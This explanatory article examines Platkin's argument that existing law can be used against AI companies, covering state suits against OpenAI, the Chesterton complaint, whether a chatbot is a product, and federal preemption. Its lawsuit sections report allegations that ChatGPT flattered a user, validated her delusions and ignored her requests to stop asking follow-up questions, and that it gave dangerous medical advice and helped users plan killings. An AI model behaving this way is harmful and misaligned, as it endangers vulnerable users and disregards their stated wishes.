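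Platkin thinks customers and attorneys general can sue chatbot companies without a special statute, just as they can sue a company that sells a dangerous space heater. If the heater catches fire, a customer who gets burned can sue over the design or the lack of a warning. If the company advertised the heater as fireproof after it had failed fire tests, the attorney general can also sue for deception.

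Platkin wants governments to impose safety requirements, but he told Redmond that without them, the courts have been "the one place where we can hold these companies accountable". He is also interested in states filling federal gaps outside AI. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office, he joined a webinar on what state attorneys general might do as the federal consumer finance bureau changed. Ballard Spahr later released it as a podcast, *Alan Kaplinsky's "Fireside Chat" with Matthew J. Platkin, New Jersey Attorney General* (2025).

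### What earlier state lawsuits achieved

Platkin expects lawsuits to change AI companies as they changed tobacco companies. Smokers had sued for four decades and won almost nothing, partly because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. From 1994 the states sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, which made blaming the smoker a less useful defence. In 1998, 46 states settled for about $206 billion over 25 years, and the companies accepted limits on advertising, including a ban on cartoon characters.

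This is good evidence that states can change an industry's conduct without an act of Congress. The settlement's effect on smoking is harder to measure because cigarette taxes and indoor smoking bans also reduced smoking.

According to RegulatingAI, Platkin also compares AI to opioids. Opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, but most of the large settlements came about 25 years after Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a remedy that slow would do little for people using today's models.

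Social media cases have moved faster. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for child exploitation and misleading the public about safety. A day later a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression and anxiety. Redmond reported that Meta and Google planned to appeal and that Platkin expected such cases to keep succeeding.

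State attorneys general then turned to OpenAI. Florida sued in June, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that many of these states' claims resemble those Meta had settled in August. Texas sued later in October, and California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

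Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, so Platkin's approach has support well outside his own party. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users, that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted state policies covering the whole industry, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

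### The Chesterton lawsuit

Platkin LLP's own suit against OpenAI began on 5 March 2026 in San Francisco County Superior Court. Blackburn (2026) reported in *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions* that a California lawyer filed the 46-page complaint, and that Platkin and his colleagues asked the court for permission to take part.

The plaintiff is Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old college employee from Pennsylvania. According to the complaint, she had used ChatGPT for work since 2023. In summer 2025, it says, she began asking it about autism after her therapist suggested she might be autistic. ChatGPT allegedly flattered her and validated increasingly irrational ideas. She exchanged 1,600 chats with it in nine days, had a psychotic episode on a family holiday soon afterwards, and later went on medical leave. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused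 any of this.

The complaint alleges design defects in GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI allegedly built it to agree with users and imitate human empathy, and removed an instruction to challenge false premises. In April 2025 the company added a memory feature that built a detailed profile of each user. Chesterton says ChatGPT kept ending its answers with follow-up questions even though she repeatedly asked it to stop. She also alleges that OpenAI had tools to interrupt dangerous conversations but did not switch them on, and that it squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release the model before a Google product.

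Her legal claims include negligent design, failure to warn and breaches of California's Unfair Competition Law, among them the unlicensed practice of psychotherapy. The psychotherapy claim is much more unusual than the basic duties Platkin describes.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The complaint cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that hundreds of thousands of users show signs of mania or psychosis every week. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some would have these symptoms anyway. Chesterton's chat logs and medical history would be better evidence, as would any internal tests showing that OpenAI knew the model reinforced delusions.

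Chesterton wants compensation, punitive damages and a refund of her subscription. She also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from validating delusions, to display prominent warnings, and to set up ways to recognise users who may be psychotic. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, so such an order would have to cover later models to make much difference.

The defendants include OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft and ten unidentified investors. Microsoft declined to comment to Redmond, and OpenAI did not reply. OpenAI has disputed the allegations in similar suits.

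California's court administration has assigned many of those suits to one San Francisco judge, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. In August 2026 he approved the team of lawyers leading them (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Chesterton's case is in the same court and concerns the same model, but neither source mentions it. A search through early December found no ruling in her case.

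Platkin has a professional stake in his argument beyond this case, because his firm will have more cases to bring if judges accept that old law covers AI. The firm also represents 35 newspaper publishers in a copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Platkin firm joins the AI copyright lawsuits in representing newspapers* (2026), and Platkin told Redmond that more technology cases were coming.

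### Is a chatbot a product?

The duties Platkin relies on are old, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot is legally a "product". Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products. In 2002, for example, a federal court in Connecticut rejected a product liability claim over the video game Mortal Kombat because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content.

*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) contrasts that decision with *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that product liability law did not apply to a service. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the case to continue. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not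 for claims arising from ideas expressed in it. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court could test her reasoning.

Her distinction helps explain why so much of Chesterton's complaint is about memory, empathy cues and follow-up questions. But the distinction is difficult to apply to a chatbot that agrees with a delusion. OpenAI's position is helped by the fact that each reply consists of words, but the tendency to agree comes from how the company trained the model, which favours Chesterton.

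In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI made two other arguments, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be weaker against Chesterton, who was the user herself, if she could prove that OpenAI knew its model validated delusions.

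State deception cases largely avoid the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because either way an attorney general has to show that the company misled people about safety. The company can still argue that "safe" is too vague to be false.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Platkin also wants states to act because the federal government has stopped enforcing part of civil rights law. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. He argued that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. He also told the US attorney general to examine whether federal law preempts state disparate impact laws, which would include New Jersey's.

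The EEOC then told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an applicant rejected by a hiring program can still sue under federal law. But she must pay for the case herself or find a lawyer willing to take the risk.

In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Platkin replied on 17 December, when his office announced New Jersey's own rules.

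A state can replace only some of what the federal government has withdrawn. New Jersey's rules don't protect applicants in states without a similar law. An executive order cannot repeal New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination, but the Supreme Court could stop the state from enforcing part of it by ruling that disparate-impact liability is unconstitutional.

### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. EINPresswire's *Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti Warns of AI Risks to Children* (2026) credits Skrmetti, a Republican, with leading a coalition of that size. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

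By November, Congress was considering a ban on state AI protections as part of a military funding bill, according to Morristown Minute's *36 AGs Warn Congress Against Ban on State AI Protections*. Platkin and 35 other attorneys general wrote to Congress on 25 November to oppose it. He said Congress should not sideline the states while AI-driven scams and harmful online interactions were growing, and pointed to reports involving children and older people (Smith, in *NJ AG Joins Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Federal Push to Block State AI*). Negotiators left the ban out of the bill text they agreed on in early December.

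Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order does not itself override any state law. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress, or a regulation that Congress has authorised, and a court decides whether that federal rule conflicts with the state's law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument throughout the dispute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

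In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would preempt state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based mainly on notice. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both sued over the original act, but no court had decided the cases yet. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had had doubts about the act since signing it in 2024.

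In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would preempt some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep stricter rules. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could still require a report within five.

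Congress had passed none of this by early December, and Democrats take control of the House in January. Platkin had thought preemption was unlikely, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, and so far he has been right about Congress.

If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would probably leave Platkin's main legal tools in place. It would preserve rules for companies that use AI and generally applicable law, which should include the LAD and consumer fraud law. It would be a greater threat to new state statutes aimed at AI developers.

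### The case for one national standard

In the December order, Trump argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating business beyond their borders. He also said Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, warning about competition from China. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models to a national standard.

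State laws could conflict. One state might require chatbot companies to keep conversations so that investigators can study users in crisis, while another might require them to delete the same conversations for privacy. Even compatible laws add costs. If every state required its own $50,000 annual audit, a company operating nationwide would pay $2.5 million a year. Google could easily afford that, but a ten-person start-up might have to close, so a patchwork of state laws could protect the companies Platkin wants to restrain by reducing their competition.

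In a lawsuit, a company may learn what the law requires only after a jury has decided against it. A verdict in Los Angeles can also change a product for users in Ohio who had no say in it.

In an interview recorded in Every's *Transcript*, Platkin's own governor, Phil Murphy, discussed why there should be a nationwide framework for regulating AI.

According to RegulatingAI, Platkin answers that states are "laboratories of democracy" that can try out rules and respond quickly to new harms. He says the federal government has been slow to adapt to new technology and that lobbying has weakened its rules. His position is easiest to defend where the states already agree. All of them prohibit deceptive business practices, so a company that tells the truth about its chatbot faces few conflicting state requirements. The patchwork objection is much stronger against detailed AI statutes that differ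 from state to state.

### Seatbelts and new drugs

Platkin rejects the idea that safety rules must slow innovation. RegulatingAI reports that he cited seatbelts and the United States' lead in pharmaceuticals despite its strict approval process. Both examples show that an industry can thrive under regulation, but not that regulation caused its success. High drug prices and public research funding also help American drug companies.

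Cars and drugs are also awkward examples for someone defending state power. Wisconsin required seatbelts in new cars before the federal government did, which supports Platkin's point about states as laboratories. But a national standard followed in 1968, and carmakers now design cars to federal safety standards. Drug companies apply for approval to one federal agency rather than to 50 states.

National standards do not always block lawsuits under state law, though. In 2009 the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug company over an inadequate warning, even though the federal regulator had approved the label. But in 2000 it had blocked a suit over a car without an airbag, because federal rules deliberately gave carmakers a choice of safety equipment. So Congress could write a national standard for AI that still allowed suits like Chesterton's.

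Drug approval is also much heavier regulation than anything Platkin is seeking in court. A company must test a drug for years before selling it, and the drug then stays the same. AI companies change their models often, so regulators would have to decide which changes required new tests.

### The new laws Platkin wants

Platkin does not think existing law is enough. RegulatingAI reports that he wants Congress to repeal Section 230 or reform it heavily, because he thinks trillion-dollar companies should not be immune when their platforms contribute to real harm. Without Section 230, a social network could be sued over a defamatory post it had never seen. Large companies could afford more lawyers and moderators, but a small forum might have to delete anything risky or shut down. A reform that limited immunity only for large platforms could avoid some of this.

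Repealing Section 230 would probably matter less for chatbots, because it covers information that someone else provides and ChatGPT composes its own replies. The provision's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not protect generative AI. A company could still argue that a reply only repeats what a user or a website wrote.

RegulatingAI says Platkin warned that deepfakes, which are fake but realistic videos, images or recordings, endanger elections and older people targeted by scammers. He acknowledged that the First Amendment and Section 230 limit what prosecutors can do. New Jersey has already decided that older law was not enough to deal with deepfakes. Blackburn notes that the state has made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent.

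Platkin's most ambitious suggestion is an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors can track uranium because it is scarce and hard to process, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it in minutes. The large data centres that train the most advanced models would be easier to monitor. But US states cannot join treaties, so this proposal would need the federal government, which Platkin considers too slow.
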